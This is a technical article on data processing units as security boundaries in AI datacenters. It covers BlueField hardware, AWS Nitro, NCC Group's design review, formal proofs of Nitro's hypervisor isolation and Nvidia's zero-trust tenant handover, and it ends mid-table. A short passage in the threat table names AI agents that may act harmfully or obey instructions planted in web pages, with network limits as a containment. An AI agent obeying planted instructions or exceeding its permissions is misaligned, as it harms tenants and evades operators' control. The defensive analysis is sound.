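# Data processing units as a security boundary in AI datacenters

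## What a DPU is and what it is meant to keep apart

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with a computer on it. It connects a server to the datacenter's network, as any network card does, but it also has its own processor cores, memory and operating system. The datacenter's operator can therefore give it work that the server's main processor would otherwise do, such as encrypting traffic, connecting to remote disks and deciding which machines may exchange data. DPUs are also called SmartNICs or, at Intel, infrastructure processing units. Kfoury, Choueiri and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs*, note that the field has no agreed definition. *A Chronological Analysis of the Evolution of SmartNICs* (2025) likens DPUs to single-board computers, which is a fair comparison, though the newest DPUs have 64 cores.

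Large cloud companies adopted DPUs mainly for financial reasons. Kfoury and colleagues give a figure of up to 30% for the share of a datacenter's processing capacity that infrastructure work uses. Moving that work to a DPU frees capacity on the main processor, which the companies can rent out. The security argument is separate and starts from what can go wrong on a server without a DPU.

### Why the host cannot guard itself

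On an ordinary cloud server, the programs of the customer (the tenant) run on the same processor and in the same memory as the firewall, virtual switch and storage software of the company that owns the machine (the operator). That processor and memory, with their operating system, are called the host. The operator relies on privilege levels to protect its software from tenants. The hypervisor, the software that divides one server into several virtual machines, has more rights than the tenants' programs, and the hardware stops those programs from reading its memory. But an intruder who gains the hypervisor's rights can stop the firewall or falsify its logs, because the firewall is just another program on a machine the intruder controls.

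The problem is older than cloud computing. Anderson (1972) warned the US Air Force in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that a single hostile user of a shared machine could modify its operating system to bypass or suspend the security controls. Operating systems at the time mostly ran with memory protection suspended for their own code, so a flaw in any part could expose the whole machine. They were also too big to validate, at 100,000 instructions or more.

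With bare metal, a tenant rents a whole physical server with no operator software on the host. The tenant is the host's administrator from the start, so they don't need to break in to control it. According to Nvidia, the industry is prioritizing bare metal for AI work to get the full benefit of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. An operator that rents out servers this way has to put its controls somewhere other than the host.

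### The parts of a DPU

*TurboRetry* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the layout of Nvidia's BlueField-3, a widely sold DPU. Its general-purpose part has 16 Arm cores and 32 GB of memory. *SkimROOT* (Batsoyol, Guiang and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same model to filter particle-physics data, reports that it has 128 GB of storage and runs Ubuntu, an ordinary version of Linux. Packets enter through the network interface hardware and need not pass through the Arm cores. A second processor, the data path accelerator, sits on the packets' path and has 16 small cores that run 256 threads and can act on every packet. Fixed-function engines handle jobs like encryption and compression. An internal switch connects the parts to each other and to the host over PCIe, the standard link between a server's processor and its add-in cards.

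Nvidia lists the newer BlueField-4 with 64 Arm cores, up to 128 GB of memory, up to 512 GB of solid-state storage and a network speed of 800 gigabits per second. The card also has its own baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate chip for remote administration, and a one-gigabit port that carries only management traffic. This port is important for security because it lets the operator send commands to the DPU without going through the host.

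Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell DPUs on the open market. Amazon, Google and Microsoft design their own, and Amazon calls its version Nitro.

### One packet, from the network to a program

Suppose a user sends a question to a chatbot that a tenant runs on a server with a BlueField card. The packet carrying the question arrives at the card's network port, where the embedded switch, a forwarding table in hardware, looks for a matching rule. If there is none, the packet goes to the card's Arm cores, where a virtual switch, software that the operator controls, determines where the packet should go and whether the operator's policy allows it.

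Nvidia's *Modes of Operation* describes two ways to let traffic through. The Arm cores can forward every packet, or they can write a rule into the embedded switch so that the hardware handles matching packets without them. The hardware route is faster. Packets must cross the card's internal PCIe switch to reach the Arm cores, and Wu and colleagues put that switch's delay at about 500 nanoseconds.

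The packet then crosses the PCIe link to the host. Nvidia's *DPU Functional Diagram* shows two network interfaces for each physical port, one for the Arm cores and one for the host. The host's interface has limited privileges. The card writes the packet into a buffer in the host's memory, the host's driver passes it to the operating system, and the operating system delivers it to the chatbot. The answer returns by the same path, so the operator's rules also govern what leaves the server.

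According to Nvidia's documentation, no traffic reaches the host until the virtual switch has loaded, after which traffic to the host is allowed by default. The card's position lets the operator filter that traffic, but someone still has to write the filtering rules.

Wu and colleagues tested how well a DPU can protect a web server by flooding the server with requests to open connections over QUIC, the protocol that HTTP/3 runs on. A QUIC server can send each new client a token and continue only if the client returns it, which blocks attackers who forge their return address. With encrypted tokens, the host alone withstood 188,000 packets a second. When a BlueField-3 DPU handled the tokens instead, the server withstood 3 million packets a second without losing any.

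### What each side has to trust

A trust boundary separates two parts of a system where one does not rely on the other to behave well. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security promise to hold. Both terms depend on whose promise is meant. *SADRA* (Rasifard, Khojasteh and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks requests to remote memory on the network cards at both ends, assumes an attacker who controls all software on the host, including the hypervisor. Its trusted computing base consists of the card's checking logic, keys and stored permissions, plus any firmware or management component that can change those permissions. By the same rule, the operator's management servers belong to the trusted computing base of every DPU they can reprogram.

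Other designs treat the DPU as untrusted. In *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology for encrypted workloads, the trusted hardware ends at the edge of the processor chip, which excludes the DPU and every other device on the PCIe link.

The card is a potential danger to the host because it delivers packets by direct memory access (DMA), reading and writing the host's memory without going through the host's processor. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* ranks DMA as the greatest risk a device poses to system integrity. *Thunderhammer* (2025), a study of attacks through PCIe devices, reports that a malicious or compromised device can potentially reach all of physical memory. To prevent this, hardware called the IOMMU (input–output memory management unit) translates the addresses a device uses and gives it access only to the regions that software has mapped for it.

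The IOMMU cannot always tell neighbouring devices apart, and the Linux kernel documentation describes bridges that let one device send data to another without going through the IOMMU. The host's operating system or hypervisor also normally configures the IOMMU, which on bare metal means the tenant does. The separation is therefore uneven, because separate hardware keeps the host out of the DPU, but keeping the DPU out of the host's memory depends on the IOMMU.

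### A test for the checkpoint

Anderson also proposed three conditions for judging any mechanism that decides who may access what, an idea now known as the reference monitor. The mechanism must always be invoked, for the operating system's own actions as well as for users' programs. It must be tamper-proof, since nobody can certify a check that an attacker can alter. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test until they are sure it is correct. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes this test almost unchanged in its catalogue of security controls, but none of the catalogue's low, moderate or high baselines requires it, according to CSF Tools' copy of the entry, *AC-25*.

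Rasifard and colleagues argue that a SmartNIC's position provides two of these properties: a check there runs on every remote request, and host software cannot tamper with it. Both claims are largely right, but they depend on conditions that matter in practice.

The claim that a DPU is "always invoked" covers only remote requests. When one program on the host reads another's files, nothing crosses the card. A GPU server also usually has several network cards. North-south traffic, between the server and users or the outside world, goes through the DPU, while east-west traffic, between GPU servers in the same cluster, has used separate adapters. When Nvidia announced its Astra architecture in 2026, it wrote that the DPU now controlled all of a server's network traffic "for the first time", implying that it did not in earlier designs. A DPU can also be configured so that traffic reaches the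 host without passing through the card's processors, as Batsoyol and colleagues did with their BlueField-3.

A subtler weakness is that the hardware rules that make the card fast can go out of date, because each reflects the operator's policy when software wrote it. Rasifard and colleagues built SADRA to address a problem of this kind, in which a permission withdrawn in one place remains in a table elsewhere. SADRA checks every request twice, first at the card of the machine that sends it and again at the card in front of the memory, where the up-to-date record is.

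Tamper resistance starts with separate hardware, but the card's management interfaces must also be closed to the host. By default, a BlueField card starts in a mode that trusts the host, and Nvidia tells operators to switch to a stricter one. An attacker might still try to replace the card's software, which secure boot is meant to prevent. As Nvidia describes it, the chip has the fingerprint of a public key burned into its fuses. When the card starts, code in read-only memory checks the key supplied with the software against this fingerprint, and each stage of the start-up then verifies the signature of the next before running it.

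Secure boot happens inside the card, where the operator cannot see it, so attestation is used to check the result. The device produces a signed report of the firmware and software it is running, and a separate verifier compares that report with the expected values. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* bases this on a hardware root of trust, a component that everything else relies on and that software cannot change. Operators can fetch the report through the card's own BMC, according to Nvidia's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*, so a compromised host cannot forge it in transit. A matching report proves only that the card runs the software its operator expected, not that the software is free of vulnerabilities.

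The card's position does not help it meet the condition about size. A DPU that runs Ubuntu has an operating system far larger than the ones Anderson thought nobody could validate. SADRA shows that a smaller checkpoint is possible. Rasifard and colleagues built its check as fixed logic on a reprogrammable chip, with no general-purpose software in the path of a request, and proved its security properties for a formal model of the design. It carried 89.5 gigabits per second, against 90 to 91 with no checks. The proof does not cover the finished hardware, physical attacks or any compromise of the trusted parts. Commercial DPUs offer weaker but still useful protection because tenants' programs do not normally run on the card, so an attacker has fewer ways to reach its software than to reach a hypervisor's.

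### The parties and what they are after

What a DPU is good for depends on whom the operator wants to keep out. Five parties matter for AI datacenters.

| Party | Where it starts | What a DPU can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Controls a virtual machine or, on bare metal, the whole host | Keep the operator's network settings, storage and keys out of its reach |
| Neighbouring tenant | Has another server on the same network, or another virtual machine on the same host | Separate the two tenants' traffic; inside one host, the hypervisor must still separate their memory |
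| Operator's staff | Hold the passwords and the management port of the DPU | Very little, since they control it |
| Outside attacker | Comes in over the network and, after a break-in, has whatever powers the tenant had | Filter traffic on the way in and limit where a captured host can connect |
| AI agent | Runs on the host with permissions from the tenant | Restrict which outside services it can reach |

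An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the actions, such as running commands or calling other services. Unlike the others, it can cause harm that nobody intended, because the model may choose badly. The model may also follow instructions that a stranger has planted in a web page.

A DPU sits at the network's edge, so how much it can protect something depends on where that thing is. Tenant traffic passes through the DPU, which can filter it and, unless the tenant has encrypted it, read it. Model weights, the numbers a model has learned in training, are files that anyone with a copy can run. A DPU can control how they arrive from storage and the routes by which they might leave, but while the model is running they are in GPU memory. Prompts and user files are in the host's memory during that time, normally in readable form.

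Credentials, meaning the passwords and keys that open other systems, are the easiest asset for an operator to move. An intruder on the host can't reach keys kept on the DPU, but anyone who breaks into the DPU gets them. Wu and colleagues therefore kept only one secret on their DPU, the master key for its tokens, and left the keys that protect users' data on the host. The host also rechecks every token before opening a connection, in case a bug in the DPU has let a bad one through.

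## Cloud servers and the AWS Nitro System

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out computers, called instances, through its EC2 service. Most are virtual machines, but some are whole servers. Every instance type that AWS has launched since the start of 2018 runs on the Nitro System, a combination of DPUs, a security chip and a small hypervisor. AWS (2024) describes the design in a white paper, *The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System*.

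AWS promises that its own staff cannot read a customer's data on these machines. An operator's staff normally control its DPUs, but with Nitro, AWS tries to limit the commands that even its own staff can give the cards.

### What Amazon moved off the host

Early EC2 servers used Xen, an open-source hypervisor. The core of a hypervisor can be small, because most of a virtual machine's instructions run directly on the processor and the hypervisor handles only the few that could affect other machines. Virtualizing disks and network connections takes much more code. According to AWS's *Traditional virtualization primer*, programs called device models imitate a disk or network card for each virtual machine and pass its requests to the real hardware. Xen runs the device models in a privileged virtual machine called Dom0, short for domain 0. On early EC2 servers, Dom0 ran Amazon Linux on the same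 physical server as the tenants' virtual machines.

De Ruiter points out that this kept the hypervisor small but left the complicated code on the server. Dom0 handled the tenants' disk and network traffic and had direct access to the hardware, so an attacker who broke into it could threaten every tenant on the machine. Dom0 also used up processor time. In *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System* (All Things Distributed, 2020), Amazon's chief technology officer wrote that years of tuning had taken the old design to its limit, and that further gains in performance and security required a new one.

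AWS moved Dom0's functions to dedicated cards one by one over several years. AWS's *The Nitro System journey* dates the end of Dom0 to the C5 instance type in 2017. Only a cut-down hypervisor based on KVM, the virtualization software in the Linux kernel, stayed on the host.

### The cards, the chip and the hypervisor

Everything that connects the server to the outside world runs on the Nitro Cards, according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*. The cards provide networking, local disks and access to EBS, Amazon's service for remote disks. They encrypt data on its way to EBS. Recent models also encrypt traffic between instances if both servers have compatible cards. The keys exist in readable form only in the cards' memory, which the host cannot access.

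The Nitro Controller is the card that manages the other Nitro cards and the rest of the server. It is the only route by which AWS's management services can reach the machine, and it stores the firmware for the whole server on an encrypted drive. When the Controller starts, it measures its own software stage by stage. If nothing has changed, it can unlock the keys it needs to continue. Otherwise, the server is immediately taken out of service. The cards usually share a case and a power supply with the host, so the building still needs physical security even though the cards are isolated.

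A server's main processor can normally rewrite the memory chips that hold its firmware. A hypervisor usually stops tenants from doing this, but a bare-metal server has none, so a tenant could leave altered firmware behind for the next customer. The Nitro Security Chip, on the main board, prevents this by intercepting access to these memory chips and blocking the main processor from updating firmware. It also holds the processor in reset at start-up until the Controller has checked the firmware. The Controller directs the Security Chip, so the chip offers no independent protection if an attacker takes over the Controller.

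The Nitro Hypervisor divides memory and processor cores among virtual machines, starts and stops them on the Controller's command, and assigns each one its share of the cards. The cards use a standard called SR-IOV, which makes one PCIe device appear as many, so tenants' data moves directly between a virtual machine and a card. AWS built the hypervisor without a network stack, general-purpose file systems, device drivers or a shell, so an attacker who got into it would find few tools and no network connection. But the attacker would still be inside the software that separates one tenant's memory from another's, so AWS later rebuilt that part. The cards do not depend on the hypervisor, so they also work on bare metal.

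### Attaching a disk, step by step

AWS's *Putting the pieces together* traces what happens when a customer attaches an encrypted EBS volume, a remote disk, to a running instance.

1. The customer sends an AttachVolume command. AWS checks the customer's identity and whether they have permission to attach this volume.
2. The services that manage EC2 and EBS call the Nitro Controller over encrypted connections. They reserve a disk device on the server's EBS card, and supply the details of the storage servers and an encrypted copy of the volume's data key.
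3. The encrypted data key goes to AWS's Key Management Service, which holds the only key that can open it. The service decrypts the data key only if the customer has permission to use that key and has recently authorized its use.
4. The Key Management Service encrypts the data key again, with a public key that belongs to this particular server, and sends it over an encrypted connection. Only that server's Nitro Card has the matching private key.
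5. The card decrypts the data key and keeps it in volatile memory while the volume is attached.
6. The Controller tells the hypervisor to assign the new device to the virtual machine, and the hypervisor signals to the virtual machine that a disk has been plugged in. On bare metal, the card signals the server's processor directly.
7. The instance reads and writes the disk as it would any other, and the card encrypts each block before sending it to the storage servers.

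The card decrypts blocks on request, so an intruder who takes over the instance can read the disk while it is attached but can't steal the key and use it elsewhere. The third step also prevents AWS's disk-management services from opening a volume on their own.

The card handles the data in readable form before encrypting it. Customers who want to avoid this can encrypt their files in the instance's operating system first, but then the key they use is in the host's memory, where an intruder might find it.

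### Components that only answer

The management side of Nitro follows a rule that AWS calls passive communication. Components wait for commands, carry them out and return results, but never initiate communication. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that the hypervisor listens to the Controller on a private PCIe channel, and the Controller listens to AWS's management services on a secure network. The Controller sends even its logs and performance figures only when the management services request them, which they do at regular intervals.

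An ordinary server opens outgoing connections all the time, so a malicious one can be hard to pick out. A break-in is easier to notice on the Nitro Controller because it is not supposed to open any outgoing connections on the management network. If it tries to, either its firmware has a bug or someone has compromised it, and AWS can raise an alarm at the first attempt. An intruder could still try to hide stolen data in replies to legitimate commands, but AWS makes that harder by having both sides check that each message contains only valid parameters.

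The rule does not restrict tenants. Their programs can open connections to the outside world, and the cards carry that traffic.

### No login for Amazon's staff

A Nitro server has no login mechanism. AWS says that even its most privileged staff can maintain a server only through a limited set of administrative commands, none of which gives access to customer data. Each command needs authentication and permission, and AWS logs each use. In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, Liguori contrasts this with typical commercial hypervisors, which give administrators full access to the system.

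AWS engineers cannot log in to a Nitro server, so they cannot investigate a fault on the server where it happens. In rare cases they have to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate debugging hardware. AWS accepts this inconvenience because any login that let engineers diagnose faults could also let them, or someone with a stolen password, look at customers' data.

AWS extends the promise to instances with GPUs or its own AI chips, requiring that the infrastructure operator have no access to model weights or the data that models process. It describes the protection as inherent to every Nitro-based instance, with no changes to the customer's code. According to AWS, the hypervisor assigns the GPU or AI chip to a virtual machine, which then uses it through a direct connection. AWS staff cannot log in to the server to copy the weights. This design restricts access but does not by itself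 encrypt the contents of GPU memory.

Amazon also wants to protect communication between AI chips. Rama (2024) reported that AWS and Nvidia were developing a system that combined Nitro with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. AWS also said that the second generation of Trainium, its own AI chip, would support an "end-to-end encrypted flow". By June 2026, AWS was claiming in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) that its design enforced confidentiality "across hardware platforms and AI accelerators".

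### What NCC Group reviewed

In late 2022 AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to examine its promises about operator access. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad*, the Spanish edition of the resulting report, assess seven claims:

- No employee can log in to the host.
- No administrative command can reach customer content on the host.
- No employee can access customer content on local disks or encrypted EBS volumes.
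- No employee can access encrypted data crossing the network.
- Administrative access always requires authentication and authorization.
- AWS always logs administrative access.
- Hosts run only tested and signed software, which employees cannot install directly.

Redford and Kuan concluded that the architecture fully supports all seven. They found no emergency procedure for bypassing the protections. Staff use short-lived tokens that work only for particular resources, and quotas limit how many systems a person can affect in a given period. An insider could still cause harm, but Redford and Kuan compared the likely impact to a small-scale hardware failure.

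NCC Group reviewed only the design. Over several weeks, it interviewed AWS's senior engineers and read documents that AWS provided. It did no practical testing and did not review in depth how AWS had built the components. The hypervisor, the Nitro Cards and their firmware, physical security and EC2's wider management services were out of scope. Redford and Kuan said that they could not vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them or whether the implementation matched the design.

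The review is therefore good evidence that AWS designed Nitro without a way in for its staff, but weak evidence that the cards and code work as designed. The seven claims cover Nitro hosts in general but do not mention GPUs or other AI chips.

AWS added the promise to its contracts at about the same time (AWS, 2023). It used the same wording in the service terms dated May 11, 2026, which state that there are "no technical means or APIs" by which staff can access customer content on a Nitro instance or an encrypted EBS volume attached to one. The clause names no remedy if the promise proves false, and it doesn't cover unencrypted EBS volumes, which customers can still choose. AWS also excludes Outposts, its servers on customers' own premises, from any commitment that depends on AWS running the physical security.

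### What AWS has proved about the hypervisor

NCC Group did not examine the hypervisor, but AWS has since produced much stronger evidence about part of it. The Nitro Isolation Engine is a small program that sits beneath the rest of the hypervisor. It controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can use (Mulligan, 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*). The rest of the hypervisor must go through the engine and cannot access customers' workloads directly (Saidi, *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*). Customers therefore rely on much less code to keep tenants' memory apart. The engine is close to the checkpoint Anderson asked for in 1972, one small enough to analyse completely.

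AWS analysed the engine by formal verification. Its engineers wrote a mathematical model of the program and proved statements about every state the model can reach, whereas tests cover only a selection of cases. They used Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step of a proof. The models and proofs grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to about 330,000 in the account that Chong, Dockins and colleagues gave at a 2026 conference. They establish the following properties for the operations they cover:

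| Property | What AWS proved |
|---|---|
| Functional correctness | Each operation does what its specification requires |
| Memory safety, termination and absence of runtime errors | The code makes no invalid memory accesses, always finishes and never hits a runtime error |
| Confidentiality | An observer cannot distinguish two states that differ only in a virtual machine's private data, except through information that the design permits to be released |
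| Integrity | Operations on one virtual machine do not affect another's private state |

Mulligan wrote in 2025 that AWS had proved functional correctness for "all operations", but the 2026 accounts are narrower. Chong and colleagues list proofs for the core commands for managing virtual machines, guest power management, various utility commands and some of the code that handles memory-access faults. The proofs do not yet cover the management of PCI devices or of the virtual interrupt controller, which delivers hardware signals to virtual machines. The PCI gap matters for AI because GPUs and Nitro Cards connect to servers as PCI devices. An error in assigning a device could give it access to the wrong tenant's memory.

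The proofs also assume that the processor and the compiler for Rust, the engine's programming language, work correctly. A 2026 AWS white paper describes the assumptions and methods in more detail. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs so they can judge whether the specification captures what customers need.

These results apply to servers with Graviton5, Amazon's own 192-core processor. InfoQ's *AWS Graviton5 Reaches General Availability with 192 Cores* (2026) lists M9g and M9gd as the first instance types. AWS promotes Graviton5 for AI agents, but M9g and M9gd are general-purpose machines, not GPU servers. Wilson describes the white paper as covering isolation "across all AWS workloads", which is much broader than the Graviton5 servers on which the engine launched. A customer who trains a model on a GPU server with an Intel or AMD processor cannot rely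 on these proofs.

AWS has separately proved that the Nitro Controller's code for reading management messages has no memory-safety errors, whatever arrives over the network. That code is an obvious target for an attacker on the management network, so the proof is valuable even though it covers only a small part of the card's software.

### Trusting Amazon

Customers still have to trust Amazon's hardware, its firmware and the people who update them. Zhou, Shan and colleagues (2023), most of them at Microsoft Research, describe the risks of relying on a cloud provider's hypervisor as "substantial". Nitro customers also rely on the provider's cards. The Controller loads the hypervisor, so anyone who installed malicious software on the Controller could undo the protections above it.

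The Nitro System has no command for reading customer data, and an update would be the most obvious way to add one. AWS can replace the Nitro cards' firmware and the running hypervisor while customers' instances continue almost undisturbed. This lets AWS fix flaws quickly, but customers would probably not notice a malicious update.

AWS says that no employee can release a Nitro update alone. *Change management for the Nitro System* describes reviews by at least one other team member or stakeholder and by an experienced EC2 engineer, followed by automated checks that staff cannot bypass. Only the automated release system can use the signing key, and it logs every use. AWS then releases updates in waves so that it can stop and reverse one that causes problems. *Nitro System security in context* lists guards, biometric checks and logged entry at AWS datacenters as protections against physical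 attacks.

These controls are serious obstacles for a dishonest employee but protect much less against Amazon itself, because the company runs the reviews, the signing system and the datacenters. If its management decided to add a way in, or a government compelled it to, Amazon could approve the change through the same process. Customers can't inspect the machines because they waive any right of physical access in the service terms.

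Amazon does not claim to have removed the need for trust. Wilson says in a presentation that "Confidential Computing fundamentally requires trust", and asks how engineers can justify that trust. Encrypted virtual machines shift some of the trust from the operator to the processor's maker. Zhou and colleagues note that the hypervisor still manages these machines' resources and can gather information about their activity through side channels, which are indirect clues such as memory-access patterns. Side channels can also leak information between tenants. AWS tries to prevent this by limiting the critical resources that customers share, according to its paper *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*.

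### Azure Boost, Titanium and CIPU

Other large cloud providers have made similar changes. Microsoft's Azure Boost moves networking, storage and host-management work from the hypervisor and host operating system to dedicated hardware and software. A separate security chip, Cerberus, checks the system's firmware. Google's Titanium moves network and storage processing to custom cards, and some storage work to other machines in the datacenter. Google's Titan chips verify that servers start with approved firmware. Alibaba's CIPU (cloud infrastructure processing unit) handles networking, storage and virtualization, and the same design supports both virtual machines and bare-metal servers.

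Outsiders can examine some of the parts. Microsoft shared the Cerberus design through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware designs. Google helped found OpenTitan, which develops an open-source security chip, although the Titan chips in Google's servers are a separate design. Microsoft, Google and Alibaba also undergo general security audits such as ISO 27001. Those audits assess how a company manages security, whereas AWS asked NCC Group to assess whether the Nitro design gives employees any way to reach customers' data.

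## Rented GPU servers with BlueField and Astra

Nvidia calls a datacenter for training and running AI models an "AI factory". Nvidia supplies many of the parts, including the GPUs, the BlueField DPUs and the software that manages them. The operator may rent the machines to tenants, who may compete with one another.

### What changes in an AI factory

A hypervisor stands between most of Amazon's EC2 customers and the hardware, but AI factory tenants often rent bare metal. They can load any driver, try to rewrite firmware and send the network cards any command. The cards have to withstand this without help from the host.

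The GPUs also have their own networks. The east-west network between GPU servers is much faster than the north-south one, because a large model runs on many GPUs that constantly exchange results. Within a rack, NVLink also connects the GPUs and lets one use another's memory directly. An operator who separates tenants on only one of these networks leaves them connected on the others.

A few large collections of data hold much of what a thief might want. Model weights may have cost a lot to train, and training data can be confidential or expensive to gather. AI datacenters also store inference context, the intermediate results a model keeps so that it doesn't have to process the same text again. This context comes from users' prompts and documents, so it can be as private as they are. Nvidia's CMX storage system lets many servers share it.

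### BlueField's three modes

A BlueField card can run in three modes. In NIC mode, the Arm cores on a BlueField-3 are inactive and the card works as an ordinary network adapter. In DPU mode, the default for cards that Nvidia sells as DPUs, the Arm cores run the operator's virtual switch and control the traffic. Both of these modes treat the host as trusted, so only the third is suitable when a tenant controls the host.

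On a rented server, the tenant can turn off DPU mode. Nvidia's documentation shows that, by default, an administrator on the host can switch the card to NIC mode with one command, which takes effect after a reset. This stops the Arm cores and any firewall running on them. Operators can block the command if they know about this default.

The third mode, zero-trust mode, is DPU mode with restrictions on the host, which cannot turn the mode on or off. The operator can take away five of the host's powers:

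- claiming ownership of the card's network port
- reading the card's hardware counters, which record traffic and performance
- tracing what the card's firmware is doing
- using RShim, an interface through which a host can reach the DPU's console and load new software onto it
- replacing the card's firmware

Operators set these restrictions individually, so a card in zero-trust mode may not have all five. Nvidia's example command for turning on the mode sets four but omits the restriction on firmware replacement, so operators should check that one separately.

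With the restrictions in place, the card appears to the host as only a standard network card. Software on the card's own Arm cores can still lift these restrictions, so zero-trust mode does not protect against an intruder who controls the card.

Even in zero-trust mode, the host sends the DPU packets and requests over PCIe, and a bug in the code that handles them could let an attacker in. Nvidia's *Operational Principles* therefore makes too strong a claim when it says that the DPU "cannot be influenced or compromised by anything running above it".

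### One server, two tenants

Two Nvidia programs can set up the cards. The DOCA Platform Framework (DPF) finds the DPUs in a datacenter, installs their operating systems and deploys services on them. Nvidia Infra Controller (NICo), which is open source, manages the whole server as well as its DPU, and handles the change from one tenant to the next. Both can install Host-Based Networking (HBN), a service that turns a BlueField card into a router.

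Suppose tenant A gives up a server and tenant B rents it next. Nvidia's *Day 0, Day 1, and Day 2 Lifecycle* and *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* describe how NICo manages the handover:

1. NICo reboots the server into its own system image, which contains a cleaning program called Scout. Tenant A's operating system is no longer running.
2. NICo removes tenant A's settings from the DPU and moves the server to an administrative network. HBN stops announcing tenant A's addresses to other routers. In a normal release, NICo waits for the DPU to confirm the move.
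3. If the operator has turned on attestation, NICo checks signed measurements of the software that started the server.
4. Scout erases the drives, cleans up the InfiniBand connection if there is one, and checks that the server's firmware has an instruction to clear the main memory.
5. NICo restarts the server, checks the firmware of the host and DPU against the approved versions, and confirms that no parts are missing. The server can then go back into the pool.
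6. When tenant B rents the server, HBN creates a separate routing table for B on the DPU and applies B's access rules. Two other programs, UFM and NMX-C, connect the server to B's machines over InfiniBand and NVLink.
7. NICo locks the firmware settings and disables the connection from the host to its BMC.
8. The server starts over the network and loads the operating system that tenant B chose. NICo does not manage that software afterwards.

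HBN's separate routing tables keep tenants apart on the north-south network. If tenant B's server sends a packet to one of tenant A's private addresses, B's table has no route to it, so HBN drops the packet. The access rules can also restrict traffic by address and port. HBN wraps each tenant's packets in an outer packet, so the datacenter's switches can carry them without identifying the tenant, and the operator doesn't have to reconfigure the switches when tenants change.

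According to Nvidia's *Network Isolation*, the DPU keeps a server on the administrative network whenever its correct configuration is unknown, so a failure tends to leave the server disconnected rather than connected to the wrong tenant. An administrator can weaken this protection by forcing the deletion of a server's record, because by default NICo then does not wait for the DPU, which might still be forwarding the old tenant's traffic.

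Checks on the host are weaker because Scout runs on the processor that tenant A has just given up. Scout starts from NICo's own image, so nothing on tenant A's drives can affect it, but the server's firmware starts first. If tenant A changed that firmware, the altered firmware could interfere with Scout or falsify its results. Attestation is the obvious way to detect this, but NICo leaves it off by default. Operators can also run it in a permissive mode that may allow a server to be reused despite a bad result. Amazon's Nitro servers have a separate chip that stops the main processor from rewriting firmware. NICo locks the firmware settings while a tenant has the server, but an implant in the BMC might still survive the handover.

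Scout checks that a firmware variable requesting a memory wipe is set to 1. The restart should then trigger the wipe, but Scout does not inspect the memory afterwards. Operators who want more assurance can cut the server's power completely.

GPU memory is a bigger concern because it holds the model weights while a model runs. Nvidia's *Key Capabilities* says NICo securely erases it between tenants. But Nvidia's detailed cleanup instructions don't include this step, and Scout's report has fields for drives, main memory and InfiniBand but none for GPU memory. A reset may clear it anyway. An operator with valuable models should ask Nvidia exactly when GPU memory is erased and how to confirm it.

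### How Astra extends the DPU's control

HBN on the DPU covers the north-south network. The east-west network uses separate cards, which Nvidia calls SuperNICs, and software on the host has traditionally configured them. On a bare-metal server the tenant controls that software, so the tenant could try to change the settings meant to separate it from other tenants.

Nvidia announced a solution, BlueField Astra, in January 2026. It is part of the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs in which each compute tray is a server. Every tray has a BlueField-4, which has twice the network bandwidth of BlueField-3, four times the memory bandwidth and, according to Nvidia, six times the computing power.

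Each ConnectX-9 SuperNIC in these trays has a direct link to the BlueField-4. The operator sends network rules to the DPU through its management port. Software on its Arm cores then installs the rules in the ConnectX-9 cards, which apply them to every packet and send measurements back to the DPU. Nvidia says tenants can use the cards to move data but cannot see or change the operator's network configuration.

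Astra therefore separates using a card from managing it. A tenant's training program sends data through the ConnectX-9 at full speed without going through the DPU. The tenant can't change the card's settings to join another tenant's network, even as the host's administrator, because it has no access to the functions that control them.

The bandwidth figures show why Nvidia did not simply send everything through the DPU. Each tray has one north-south path of 0.8 terabits per second through BlueField-4, and four east-west paths of 1.6 terabits per second:

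0.8 + (4 × 1.6) = 7.2 Tb/s

The east-west paths account for 6.4 terabits of this, or 89%. BlueField-4's network interface could carry only an eighth of those 6.4 terabits, even if it carried no other traffic.

Nvidia's claim that the DPU "controls" this traffic is reasonable if it means that the DPU sets the rules, but misleading if readers take it to mean that the DPU inspects the traffic. A security program on the Arm cores can examine north-south packets that the operator sends to it, but for most east-west traffic it has only the measurements that the ConnectX-9 cards report. If a tenant copied its neighbour's data over a connection that the rules allowed, those measurements might not reveal it.

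The ConnectX-9 cards are also part of the trusted computing base, because a card that failed to enforce its rules would break the separation even if the DPU had configured it correctly. After the operator withdraws a permission, the cards may also keep applying it until they receive an update, which is the problem SADRA addresses.

It is less clear how much of this an operator can automate today. Nvidia's *FAQs* for NICo list tenant separation on Spectrum-X, Nvidia's east-west Ethernet network, for a future release, but *Key Capabilities* already lists it. Nvidia's zero-trust deployment guides from December 2025 and December 2026 both use BlueField-3, which predates Astra.

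Nvidia also calls the north-south side Scale-In, a name that covers BlueField-4, DOCA and Spectrum-X Ethernet. *AI networking adds security* (Albertson, 2026) dates Scale-In's introduction to August and quotes Gilad Shainer, a senior vice president at Nvidia, as saying that operators need more security because so many AI agents now run on their machines. Scale-In is mainly a way of combining and selling these products. The boundary still depends on the DPU for north-south traffic and on Astra's rules for the rest.

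### NVLink is outside the DPU's control

Nvidia's DPU controls the traffic on a tray's Ethernet connections but does not manage NVLink, which also carries data in and out of the tray. NMX-C, a program that can run on one of the rack's NVLink switches, manages NVLink instead. Nvidia's claim that the DPU controls all of a server's network traffic is therefore not true of NVLink.

Each network in an AI factory has its own way of separating tenants:

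| Network | What it connects | What separates tenants |
|---|---|---|
| North-south Ethernet | Servers with users, storage and the outside world | HBN on the DPU |
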